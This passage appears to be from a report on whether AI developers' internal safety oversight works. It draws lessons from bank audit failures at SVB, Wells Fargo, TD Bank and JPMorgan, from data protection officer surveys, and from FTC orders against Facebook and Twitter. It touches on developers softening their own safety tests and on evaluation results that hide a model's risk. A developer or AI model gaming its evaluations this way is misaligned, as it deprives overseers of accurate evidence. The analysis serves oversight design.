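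Skill should matter at AI developers too, but it has to be measured differently. A certificate in accounting or internal audit is no evidence that someone would spot a faulty hacking test. The team's hourly cost would also be misleading, since AI researchers are expensive whether or not they know about auditing. A better measure would be how many planted faults a reviewer finds.

The bank index would also need changes before anyone could apply it to AI developers. Ellul and Yerramilli define a chief risk officer as someone whose only job is managing risk across the whole company. Jared Kaplan would not count, because he is Anthropic's chief science officer and, apparently, also its Responsible Scaling Officer. Without that condition, the index would measure an officer's standing, which is high for a co-founder like Kaplan, but not the officer's separation from the business.

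A larger difference is how quickly mistakes become visible. A bank's risk officer gets regular feedback from bad loans and falls in the share price, even if the largest losses come as a surprise. A faulty test that makes a model look safe may have no consequences for the developer for months. AI safety officers therefore have fewer chances to learn which of their judgements were wrong, and boards have less evidence of whether an officer is any good. Ege found that companies with good audit teams also tended to have less bribery and other misconduct outside the accounts. This is some evidence that the benefits extend beyond finance, but the finding was weaker than the one for accounting.

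There are too few AI developers for researchers to repeat these studies on them soon. Suppose serious failures happen in 10% of years at developers with weak internal audit and 7% at developers with strong audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 2,700 developer-years of data, which would take 225 years to collect from twelve developers.

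A developer could get an answer much sooner by planting harmless errors in copies of old test results, assigning the copies at random to reviewers who report either to the research lead or to the board, and counting how many errors each group finds and how many it passes on. Both groups would work in the same company culture, so culture could not explain a difference between them. The separate counts would also show whether the company needed more skilled reviewers or better protected ones. The reviewers would have to believe that the results were real, and someone other than their manager would have to run the trial.

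## Why did audit and risk functions at banks fail to stop problems?

Large banks already have most of what reformers want AI developers to build, including permanent audit teams, chief risk officers and direct reporting lines to the board. These functions did not prevent four costly failures that came to light between 2012 and 2024. At each bank, somebody saw signs of trouble well before the public did. Some warnings never reached the board, and executives did too little about others.

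### What supervisors require

The main international expectations for bank auditors are 20 principles from 2012, now part of *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators. Like the auditors' own standards, the principles call for a direct line to the board and unrestricted access to records. Under the principles, every bank should also have a permanent audit function that covers all its activities, and the businesses that auditors check should have no influence over the auditors' pay. If senior managers and the risk function seriously disagree about the bank's risks and the risk function has not told the board, the head of audit should tell it.

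In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sets "heightened standards" for the large ones. These require a bank's audit plan to account for its risk profile and emerging risks, and its pay schemes to reflect the problems that auditors and risk officers find. In the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), a ruling on two former Wells Fargo auditors, the acting Comptroller treated the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards as only a baseline for bank auditors.

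Supervisors assess an audit function's standing, expertise and pay, and much of their evidence comes from how people behave. An examiner might ask whether the head of audit ever meets the directors without the chief executive, who writes the head of audit's appraisal, and whether the board approved enough money along with the audit plan. Supervisors also expect to hear promptly when a bank changes its head of audit, and should consider meeting the one who left. This is an easy safeguard, and someone who has lost an argument with the chief executive has less reason to be tactful after leaving.

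The American rules may soon cover far fewer banks. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would reduce the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards*. A bank as large as Silicon Valley Bank, which had $217 billion of assets at its peak, would be well below the new threshold, although the Federal Reserve, not the OCC, supervised that bank.

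### Silicon Valley Bank: audit looked elsewhere

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

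The bank's auditors left its risk function out of their audit plans for 2020 and 2021, despite signs that the function was weak. Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2023) told the board this in a confidential letter dated 31 May 2022, which became public after the bank failed. They also found that the board's risk committee had not met privately with the chief risk officer. The board relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the performance of the chief risk officer and the chief auditor, who were supposed to check management.

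The examiners gave the bank until 31 August to produce plans for fixing these problems. By then it had no working chief risk officer. Laura Izurieta had stopped doing the job in April and left in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). Interest rates rose from 0.25% to 4.5% between March and December 2022.

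The vacancy was a bad sign, but it cannot explain why the bank held so many long-term bonds, because it had bought most of them by the end of 2021. A risk officer could still have objected when the bank removed its hedges, the contracts that protected it against rising rates. There was also good reason to object from July 2022, when the bank began repeatedly failing its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could pay out withdrawals in a crisis. According to the Federal Reserve, managers arranged more funding, but slowly, and switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests. The new assumptions hid some of the danger that the tests had detected.

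On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2 billion from investors. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day. On 10 March, as customers asked for another $100 billion, California's regulator closed the bank.

### Wells Fargo: the board heard good news

Thousands of Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts for customers without their permission. Regulators estimate that they opened millions. This happened even though the bank's audit department had about 1,100 staff and its chief auditor, David Julian, answered to the chair of the board's audit committee.

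According to the acting Comptroller's decision, Paul McLinko, who ran audits of the retail bank, received several warnings about dishonest selling in 2013. On 3 January one of his staff emailed him that the head of the bank's investigators was most concerned about dishonest selling and blamed much of it on sales targets. In August McLinko received a report of 822 cases in a single quarter, and in November he received another about 177 bankers under investigation in one scheme, 30 of whom had already lost their jobs. He testified that he had not read all of the November report or passed any of it to Julian.

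In October 2013, Julian also read a Los Angeles Times article about the misconduct and raised the subject with a committee of senior managers, but he told the directors something very different.

| Date | What the audit leaders knew or did | What audit told the board or its committees |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | They had planned no audit of how branches opened accounts | Risk management at the retail bank was satisfactory |
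| May 2015 | Los Angeles had just sued the bank over its sales practices | Audits had found nothing systemic |
| July 2015 | The OCC had just issued five formal criticisms | A new audit of account opening would cover sales practices |
| October 2015 | McLinko dropped sales practices from that audit; the audit team privately rated the bank's management of the problem "needs improvement" | Nothing about either |
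| November 2015 and February 2016 | McLinko had still not told Julian about the change | The audit would cover sales practices |
| September 2016 | The scandal broke; Julian wrote that he did not think audit had tested for this activity | – |
| May 2017 | The bank had already abolished its sales targets | Management of sales practices had been weak |

The bank's retail managers also had too much influence over the people auditing them. McLinko told his team that he wanted those managers to see auditors as partners. He let the retail bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, change a draft audit report, and assured her and her boss that audit's reports to the board's committee would contain no surprises. In 2016 a committee advising on bonuses recommended cutting Russ Anderson's bonus by only 4%, or $9,100. Julian attended to give his views on risk. He knew about the OCC's five criticisms,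 a consultant's critical report and his own team's low rating, but the acting Comptroller found no evidence that he mentioned any of them.

Julian argued in his defence that he had met professional standards and that others had already told the board about the problem, so repeating it would have hidden more useful information. He has a point about who else knew, since the senior managers' risk committee had listed sales conduct among the bank's biggest risks since January 2014. An OCC examiner wrote in a May 2015 email that the agency's focus on audit was giving management a "free ride", according to American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*. But even a well-informed board would have taken comfort from a chief auditor who said that his team had looked and found nothing systemic, and that assurance gave directors less reason to press the chief executive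 than if he had said nothing.

### What personal liability amounted to

The OCC can fine individual bank employees and bar them from the industry. In January 2020 it sought $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko. They did not settle, and the OCC later raised the amounts to $7 million and $1.5 million. Julian calls the increase retaliation, while the acting Comptroller said it was justified by new evidence of how widespread the misconduct was. The acting Comptroller imposed the higher fines in January 2025, after a 38-day hearing before one of the agency's own judges.

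Both men appealed to a federal court. In April 2025 the OCC (2025) settled for $100,000 from Julian and $50,000 from McLinko, and ordered both men to cease and desist from unsafe practices. Neither admitted wrongdoing, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025). Julian's fine was less than 1% of the $12 million or more that Wells Fargo had paid him between 2012 and 2016.

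The acting Comptroller had fined Russ Anderson $10 million and banned her from banking, partly because she "failed to credibly challenge" the bank's incentive pay (OCC, 2025). Reg Report's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025) reports that a new order announced in November 2025 replaced that one. She paid nothing and may work at a bank again if she shows the new order to its president or chief executive, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

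The settlements mean that no independent court ever tested the findings, but they do not establish that the auditors did their jobs well. The retired judge who heard the cases told American Banker that the OCC may have expected to lose in the federal courts, which had become hostile to agencies that use their own judges. Much of the evidence is hard to dismiss because it comes from the auditors' own emails and testimony.

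The OCC collected more than $43 million from former Wells Fargo executives, including $17.5 million from the chief executive and $1.25 million from the chief risk officer. For the two auditors and Russ Anderson, the proceedings were probably a greater punishment than the fines. They lasted more than five years, and the bank's insurance paid for the defence, which may have cost over $100 million. Future auditors could conclude that staying silent is risky, or that it would cost them little if their employer has good insurance.

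### TD Bank: no money for the repair

Banks have to watch their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. According to the Department of Justice, TD Bank's automatic monitoring covered only about 8% of its American transactions by volume between January 2018 and April 2024. It left out most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries many wages and bill payments. About $18.3 trillion in transactions went unmonitored.

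Both TD Bank's own auditors and federal regulators had raised concerns about the bank's monitoring programme, but it stayed "effectively static", according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. Executives postponed and cancelled projects that would have improved it. They were enforcing what they called the "flat cost paradigm", under which no budget, including the one for stopping money laundering, was supposed to grow from one year to the next.

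If wages rise by 3% a year, a flat budget pays for about 23% less staff time after nine years. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* dates the bank's deficiencies from January 2014 to October 2023, and both its profits and its risks grew during that time. One criminal network dumped piles of cash on the bank's counters. Another allegedly withdrew 40 to 50 times the daily limit for a personal account from cash machines.

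The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, and the settlement cost it about $1.8 billion. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of auditors finding a problem that executives would not pay to fix. Under the Basel principles, a head of audit should tell the board about findings that remain unfixed. Directors can easily note a finding about weak monitoring and then forget it, so the report should also include what the repair would cost and who refused to pay for it.

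### JPMorgan: a new model for an inconvenient limit

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades in complex credit derivatives. The bank limited its traders' risk partly by capping value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on an unusually bad day. In January the traders' office exceeded its limit. At the end of that month the bank began using a new model that cut the estimate by about half, which put the office back within the limit without making its trades any safer.

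The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), as summarised in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, reports that this model's author worked for the traders and had never built a value-at-risk model before. He worked in a hurry and under heavy pressure. Parts of the model were flawed or untested, and someone had to load important trading data by hand every day. The bank's model reviewers approved it anyway, and the arrangements for writing it broke none of the bank's rules.

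The traders went on to break other limits. Staff routinely reported the breaches to managers, risk personnel and the traders themselves, but nobody began an in-depth review or ordered an immediate cut in risk, according to the Senate report quoted in Common Dreams' *Report Reveals JP Morgan Lying, Scheming, Rogue Trader, Quelle Surprise* (2013). On 10 May the bank told investors about heavy losses.

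Common Dreams argues that the bank adopted the model to cover up the breaches. The haste and the errors are easier to establish than the motive, but the model would have needed careful checking even if everyone was honest. Like Tarn's score of 14, the new estimate was wrong in the direction that suited the people waiting for it. Sensible rules would keep the old measure running alongside the new one for several months, and bar anyone from changing a measure while they are breaching the limit that depends on it.

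### Not seeing, not telling, not acting

An internal check can fail because nobody detects the problem, because those who detect it do not tell the people with the power to act, or because those people do nothing. Every bank discussed here had more than one of these failures.

| Bank | Not seeing | Not telling | Not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVB | Auditors skipped the risk function for two years | Managers gave the full board inadequate information about risks | Managers softened the stress tests they were failing |
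| Wells Fargo | Auditors did not test for misconduct in branches from 2014 to 2016 | The chief auditor reassured the board | Managers kept the sales targets until after the scandal |
| TD Bank | The system ignored most transactions | Auditors and regulators did raise concerns | Executives would not raise the budget |
| JPMorgan | A faulty model understated the risk | The bank hid losses from regulators | Managers allowed breaches to continue |

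The entry about SVB's board comes from the Federal Reserve, and the one about JPMorgan's hidden losses comes from the Senate report, as described by the Los Angeles Times (2013).

Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Skilled auditors with enough time can find more problems, but they would have made little difference at TD Bank, where executives already had the findings. Protecting auditors' pay and jobs makes it easier for them to deliver bad news. When executives know about a problem and don't fix it, someone outside management needs to hear about it in time and have the power to overrule them.

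One failure also makes the next one easier. The auditors at Wells Fargo had not tested account opening in branches, so Julian could report that audits had found nothing systemic, and no test results contradicted him. Shared Assessments, citing the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo, notes that audit rated the retail bank's risk culture "strong" in 2013 and 2014 and "satisfactory" as late as March 2016. Boards should ask which tests support such ratings.

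### Supervisors were slow too

Government examiners had the power to force changes at these banks, but they often used it late. The Federal Reserve did not lower SVB's ratings until August 2022. According to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, Federal Reserve staff then spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did find.

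The examiners also paid too little attention to the bank's bonds. All three urgent findings in their May 2022 letter concerned governance: the board, the risk programme and internal audit. The inspector general found that examiners should have looked much harder at how rising interest rates were affecting the bank's investments, and that the team supervising large banks tended to concentrate on risk management and its processes. The examiners' criticisms of governance were correct, but they would have been more useful alongside an estimate of how much money the bank stood to lose.

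The OCC acknowledged in 2017 that it had identified significant problems with Wells Fargo's sales practices and had not acted on them in time. American Banker reports that a government watchdog later found that the OCC's top examiner at Wells Fargo had improperly tipped off the bank about an investigation. The Senate investigators also criticised the OCC for failing to discover the JPMorgan trades and investigate them properly. An outside supervisor can therefore fail in the same ways as an internal auditor, including by growing too close to the people it supervises.

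### Why failures give a distorted picture

Investigators write long reports about banks that fail. If a chief auditor had persuaded a bank's board to abolish its sales targets in 2013, there would have been no scandal and no report. Supervisors' letters to banks are normally confidential, so the public can read the one to SVB only because the bank collapsed.

This can make warnings look far less effective than they are. Suppose that 100 banks each develop a dangerous problem. Auditors find and report 90 of the problems, and boards fix 72 of those, or 80%. The other 28 banks have disasters, 10 because nobody noticed the problem and 18 because the board ignored the auditors. Someone who studied only the disasters would find that boards ignored a warning in 64% of them, and might conclude that warnings are useless.

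The four cases therefore cannot show how often internal audit fails. The statistical studies of banks are better evidence of that, because they include banks that came through the crisis well. Investigators also know in hindsight which of the many risks on a committee's list turned into a disaster, while directors at the time had to choose among all of them. The cases are better evidence of how these functions fail, particularly where emails and minutes from the time record who knew what.

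### What banks have that AI developers lack

Large banks have government examiners who follow them from year to year, can read their confidential records and can order them to fix problems by a set date. None of the AI laws and codes described earlier gives officials such a continuous role inside a developer. The evaluators OpenAI has invited in can publish criticisms but have no government authority to order changes. Bank examiners acted slowly, so resident examiners at AI developers would be a partial solution at best, but they would give a safety officer someone to talk to who already understood the company.

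Bank auditors can also face personal penalties, but the AI laws fine only companies. Copying only this part of banking would be risky. The threat of penalties did not stop Wells Fargo's auditors from reassuring the board, and safety officers who could be fined but could not stop a release might just write more memos to protect themselves. Few qualified people would want that job. Liability makes more sense for officers who have real authority, and for executives who overrule them.

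An easier idea to borrow is the Basel principle on disagreements between management and the risk function. It would fill the gap in Anthropic's scaling policy on disputes between the chief executive and the RSO. A rule that someone else must tell the board about any serious dispute would take almost no effort to adopt, and would not depend on the officer's willingness to bypass the chief executive.

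A settled way of measuring risk is the hardest thing for AI developers to copy from banks. Anyone with a list of SVB's bonds could have used market prices to work out how much the bank had lost. There is no market price for a model's ability to break into a computer network, and two competent teams can get very different results by giving the model different tools or time limits. AI developers have one advantage in that they can save a model and repeat a doubtful test, while a bank cannot rerun a crisis. But developers also design most of the tests and choose the thresholds. A developer that kept failing its own test could change the assumptions, as SVB did, and outsiders would have much less information to help them notice.

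## When does internal oversight become ceremonial?

Wells Fargo had a large audit department that answered to the board but did not test the bank's branches for the misconduct behind its biggest scandal. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for this kind of gap between an organisation's formal structure and its practice. Their theory explains how a company can set up a safety post in good faith and still leave it unable to do much. Experience with privacy officers, whom many organisations must appoint by law, only partly supports the theory. Most of these officers seem to have some influence, but the features of the post that outsiders can easily check are stronger than the rest.

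### How a real post turns into a ceremony

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic account of how formal structures become ceremonial. Regulators, investors and professional bodies come to share a view of what a responsible organisation looks like, which might include a safety policy, a review committee and a named officer. Meyer and Rowan call such views myths because people accept them without checking whether the structures work. An organisation that adopts the structures gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, even if its work does not improve.

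Oversight starts to become ceremonial when its requirements get in the way of the work. Suppose a full safety review takes eight weeks and the product ships in two. The organisation would miss the launch if it followed the review process but lose its legitimacy if it abolished it, so the easiest option is to keep the review as official policy and let staff work around it.

In a decoupled organisation, the gap between formal policy and actual practice can last for years because people avoid looking at it closely. Managers assume that the safety officer is doing the job, and the officer assumes that managers have passed on everything important, so the gap can persist without anyone lying. An internal audit does look closely, which gives managers a reason to keep auditors away from the gap or give them something harmless to check.

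*The Audit Society* (1997), a book by the accounting professor Michael Power about the spread of auditing in Britain, describes how auditors end up checking harmless things. Auditors who cannot easily judge the work itself check the system that controls it. They ask whether a procedure exists, whether someone followed it and whether there is a record. Staff then put their effort into producing records. At Tarn, an auditor could confirm in an hour that the officer had signed off the hacking test, but reading the transcripts would take days.

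The law can reward this behaviour. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied American employers after Congress banned discrimination without specifying how to prevent it. Employers set up grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to other companies. Judges then began to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment. In a 2011 study of about 1,000 federal rulings from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to the structures without examining whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to write the standard that courts applied to them. The new laws on AI developers are just as vague about internal governance, so developers may be able to do the same.

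Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that this result is predictable whenever the law reduces a company's liability for having an "effective" compliance programme. Courts and agencies can see the programme but don't have enough information to judge its effects, so a company can get the legal benefit from one that only looks good. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct and thought they might be largely window dressing. That now looks too harsh as a general verdict, since later studies linked skilled auditors and powerful bank risk officers to better results. But courts and agencies still have trouble judging programmes, because those studies measured pay, certification and influence, which a judge would rarely examine.

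### Posts created for show can gain real power

A person appointed to a symbolic post may still take the job seriously. They may recruit others who care about the subject, learn who really makes decisions and build up records that are awkward to ignore.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, which compared several ways of getting more women and Black people into management at 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. The broadest gains followed when an employer made someone responsible for the goal, through a staff post, a committee or a formal plan. Diversity training did much less, but it worked better where someone was already responsible. The study followed workplaces over time, so lasting differences between employers cannot explain the result. But an employer's growing commitment might have led it both to create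 the post and to promote more women.

The same rule can also be a formality in one part of an organisation and strongly influence what people do in another. Garry Gray and Silbey observed safety practices at several sites and found that staff saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their relationship with it was. This suggests that a safety officer who regularly talks to officials may be able to use a law that colleagues regard as a nuisance.

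### What a survey of data protection officers found

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a large test of the theory. It requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer must have adequate resources, take no instructions on how to do the job and report directly to the highest level of management. The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. On paper, the post is much stronger than anything in California's or New York's AI laws.

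The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, coordinated a survey about data protection officers in 2023. Its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports 17,490 replies, a response rate of about 28%, with 15,108 from organisations and only 2,382 from officers. The results are probably too favourable, since most respondents were describing their own employer's compliance to a regulator. The overall figures are also averages or medians of national results, so a country with a handful of replies counts as much as one with thousands.

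Public bodies had the worst shortage of resources. In surveys of private organisations, an average of 91% of respondents said the officer had enough resources, compared with 66% in surveys of public bodies. Fewer than half of officers worked full time, and about a third served more than one organisation. Of the officers who had a budget, only 47% controlled it. One regulator observed that an officer may hesitate to criticise managers who could cut the officer's budget in response.

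Conflicting duties were common. About a third of respondents had the data protection officer draft and carry out impact assessments, which the officer is supposed to judge independently. About 17% had the officer take part in decisions about how to use personal data. Some outside law firms served as a client's data protection officer and could also have to defend that client in court over data protection. About 14% of respondents admitted that the officer received instructions on how to do the job.

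The most common arrangement was one or two reports a year to top management, and about 17% of respondents expected to make no reports at all. Privacy problems may develop slowly enough for this to be tolerable. But at Anthropic's 2026 pace, a safety officer who reported twice a year would see four or five major launches between reports.

Officers gave a less flattering picture than organisations did.

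| | Organisations' answers | Officers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's tasks have a clear written description | 86% | 71% |
| The organisation always consults the officer on data protection issues | 28% | 21% |
| The officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 61% | 47% |
| The officer also has a management role | 8% | 19% |

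This gap looks like decoupling, with organisations describing the post as it exists on paper while officers describe the work they actually do. But only two regulators surveyed both groups. Most surveyed just one, so part of the gap may reflect differences between countries.

About 86% of respondents had a written description of the officer's tasks, but only 35% always recorded their reasons for rejecting the officer's advice, and another 18% did so most of the time. Someone can write a job description in an afternoon and show it to any inspector. Recording reasons would constrain managers more, because they would have to admit each time that they overruled their own expert.

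When the EDPB announced the survey results, it called them "encouraging" because most respondents said that officers had the means to do their job and that organisations generally followed their opinions. That reading is reasonable, and it counts against the view that such posts are usually ceremonial. However, the survey didn't measure whether these conditions protected people's data.

### Facebook's protected officers

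The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tried to prevent decoupling by protecting the officers. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook over privacy violations, which took effect after a court approved it in April 2020, required the company to designate compliance officers to run its privacy programme. According to the FTC, a new committee of independent directors approves these officers, and only that committee, not the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can remove them.

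Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the shareholders' votes, so the committee needed protection too. Under the terms the FTC (2019) describes, removing a member over good-faith work on the committee takes two-thirds of the votes, more than he had. The committee must also meet an outside assessor every quarter without managers present, according to an FTC fact sheet.

Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) promised fundamental changes in how the company worked. Under the FTC order, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must send the agency separate certificates of compliance each quarter. An officer who thinks the company is breaking the order must therefore either refuse to sign or sign a statement they believe is false. Anthropic's scaling policy has no comparable requirement for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

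In May 2023 the FTC nevertheless alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had "repeatedly violated its privacy promises" and was still breaching its obligations. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) quotes this allegation to argue that X, formerly Twitter, deserves gentler treatment than Meta. The allegation gives reason to doubt that protection from dismissal is enough by itself. An officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss may still lack staff or information, or may prefer to avoid conflict. But the allegation does not establish that Meta broke the order, or whether the officers missed the problems, reported them or accepted them.

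### Twitter's officers resign

The FTC's 2022 order against Twitter used much of the same design. The *Decision and Order* required Twitter to designate at least one qualified employee to be responsible for its privacy and security programme, but that clause gave whoever held the post no protection. Twitter also had to assess the privacy risks of new products before launch and send the written programme to its board at least once a quarter.

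Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and became its only director, so the board meant to oversee the programme consisted solely of the person running the company.

Layoffs affecting half the company's employees began on 3 November, according to Fortune (2022). Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer, lost about half his team, 15 or 16 people, to layoffs and resignations, according to testimony unsealed by a court and reported in *Musk's conduct in spotlight of US FTC privacy probe of X* (Swift, 2024).

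Kieran resigned on 10 November, a day after Lea Kissner, the chief information security officer, and Marianne Fogarty, the chief compliance officer. A report to the FTC on the company's compliance was due soon, according to The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns* (2022). In a resignation email, Kissner complained of "great personal risk" from the new leadership's decisions and described having warned the leadership about the possible consequences of halving the privacy and security compliance staff.

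Kieran later testified that the firings and layoffs had left nobody responsible for about 37% of the privacy programme's controls, as CyberScoop reported. According to Fortune (2023), Kissner testified that the company had effectively dismantled some of its protections, including launch reviews and limits on access to data.

The remaining staff worried that they might be personally liable. At a late-night meeting on 10 November, Musk told them that he alone was responsible and that the company's relationship with the FTC was good. Meanwhile, the company was rushing out Twitter Blue, a subscription that let anyone buy the blue tick that had marked verified accounts. Kissner and others had warned Musk and his advisers that it would lead to impersonation, but he went ahead anyway, and impersonation promptly followed. A former security and privacy expert at the company testified that Twitter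 Blue had not gone through a proper review.

Events the following month suggest that the programme had not become wholly ceremonial. Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside writer "full access to everything at Twitter", according to a letter to Congress from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan (FTC, 2024). The letter describes how long-serving security employees intervened because the access might have exposed private user data and broken the order. The company had already set up an account and a laptop for the writer. Employees instead looked up material for the outsiders, who got no direct access.

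Khan was defending her agency's investigation and had a motive to present the order as effective, but two former Twitter managers gave similar accounts under oath. The three senior officers had already left, so less prominent employees stopped the breach. They had the expertise to build a safer alternative quickly, and the order gave them a good reason to insist on it. A programme can therefore keep working for a while after losing its leaders, if some of the staff still know what the rules are for.

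X has since rebuilt at least part of the function, hiring a new global head of privacy who is also its data protection officer. Its first outside assessor, EY, resigned in early 2023. According to X's petition, the replacement, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. FTI tested controls as well as reading documents, so its findings are better evidence than X's own assurance, although X chose which ones to quote.

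The petition, filed in May 2026, asks the FTC to cancel the order or end it by the close of the year. X complains that compliance has diverted almost $17 million to "paperwork". It also counts the departures of its privacy and security chiefs among the ways it is now a different company, even though Kissner resigned in protest at decisions made under its present owner. The FTC (2026) invited public comments. In July, three senators urged it to reject the petition, according to MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026).

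### Signs of a working function

The survey and the two cases suggest some things to look for at an AI developer. Each can mislead.

| Sign | What suggests a working function | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | Reviews sometimes delay, alter or stop a release | An officer may never use a veto because managers fix problems first, or because the officer doesn't dare |
| Findings closed on time | Managers fix serious findings by the agreed date, and someone retests the fix | Auditors may raise only easy findings, or accept a new policy document as a fix |
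| Access refused | Refusals and long delays are rare, and the board hears about them | Nobody refuses an auditor who never asks for anything sensitive |
| Budget against workload | Reviewers' time keeps pace with the number and complexity of launches | A large team may mostly produce records, while a small one may borrow good experts |
| Who can dismiss the officer | People outside management must approve | Directors may defer to the chief executive, who can also cut the officer's staff instead |
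| Advice rejected | Managers record their reasons and the board sees them | Officers may stop giving advice that they expect managers to reject |

An unused veto is especially hard to interpret. Suppose a company launches eight models in a year and its safety officer blocks none of them. If the officer is effective, managers will fix most problems before asking for approval, so perhaps only 5% of the models they submit deserve a veto. The chance of a year without a veto is then 0.95⁸, or about 66%, compared with 100% if the officer is powerless. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the officer was effective rather than powerless should lower that estimate only to about 40%.

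The answer depends heavily on how much managers fear a veto. If 20% of the models they submit deserve one, an effective officer would have only about a 17% chance of vetoing nothing all year. The chance that an officer who vetoed nothing is effective then falls to about 14%.

An effective officer should leave evidence of smaller interventions before the final decision, such as a test that staff had to repeat, a safeguard they added after the officer raised a question, or a launch delayed by a week. If a year's records contain neither vetoes nor these smaller interventions, deterrence is a much less likely explanation for the lack of vetoes.

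The EDPB survey is ambiguous in the same way. In every country, fewer than 5% of respondents said that an organisation had dismissed or penalised its data protection officer for doing the job. The legal protection may be working, or few officers may do anything a manager would want to punish.

Managers can easily raise the share of audit findings closed on time without making anything safer. If they close 18 of 20 by the deadline, the rate is 90%, but that is a poor result if the 18 were out-of-date forms and the other two were a faulty hacking test and missing incident logs. The age of the oldest serious finding is harder to manipulate, and anyone tracking it at TD Bank would have seen that executives were leaving known weaknesses unfixed for years.

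A budget's trend is more informative than its total. When Kieran lost half his team, each remaining person had about twice as much work, even before the company sped up its launches. An AI developer that doubles its releases while its review staff stays the same size has also halved the staff available for each release, even though the budget looks unchanged.

The rule on who can dismiss the officer is the easiest sign to check because it is written down, but how well it protects the officer depends on who applies it. Facebook's officers answer to a committee whose members Zuckerberg cannot easily remove. At Twitter in November 2022, a rule that only the board could dismiss Kissner would have left the decision to Musk.

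## Do safety teams at AI developers have enough staff, skill and independence?

Outsiders cannot tell whether safety teams at the leading AI developers are big enough, because the companies do not publish their safety headcount or spending. The best outside estimate, from March 2026, is 373 safety staff at four developers that together employ more than 11,000 people. OpenAI has dissolved or merged several of its safety teams since 2024, and in July 2026 it put the rest under an executive who is also responsible for research. Other developers also mix safety with research, which helps testers notice problems but makes it harder for them to delay a launch.

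### Counting safety staff

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's republication of a Bloomberg column, reports that 373 people do safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their combined workforce. Anthropic accounts for 119 of them. The companies declined to give the columnist staffing figures, so she used a count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

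The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included temporary safety fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). It also counted people with generic job titles, but probably missed some whose safety work does not appear in public sources. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figures too low but would not supply their own. Even if the true total were three times as high, it would be only about 10% of the workforce.

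A larger problem is that the count mixes very different jobs. It covers people who secure the company's systems, train models to behave well, or work on users' mental health. The number who could have spotted the faulty hacking test at Tarn is unknown but must be smaller than 373.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveys the companies and asks how many full-time technical staff work on each safety research team. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without giving numbers. They and Meta did the same in the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

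| Developer | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together | 373 | Glass.ai's search of public profiles, March 2026 |
| Anthropic | 119 | The same search; Anthropic says it is much too low |
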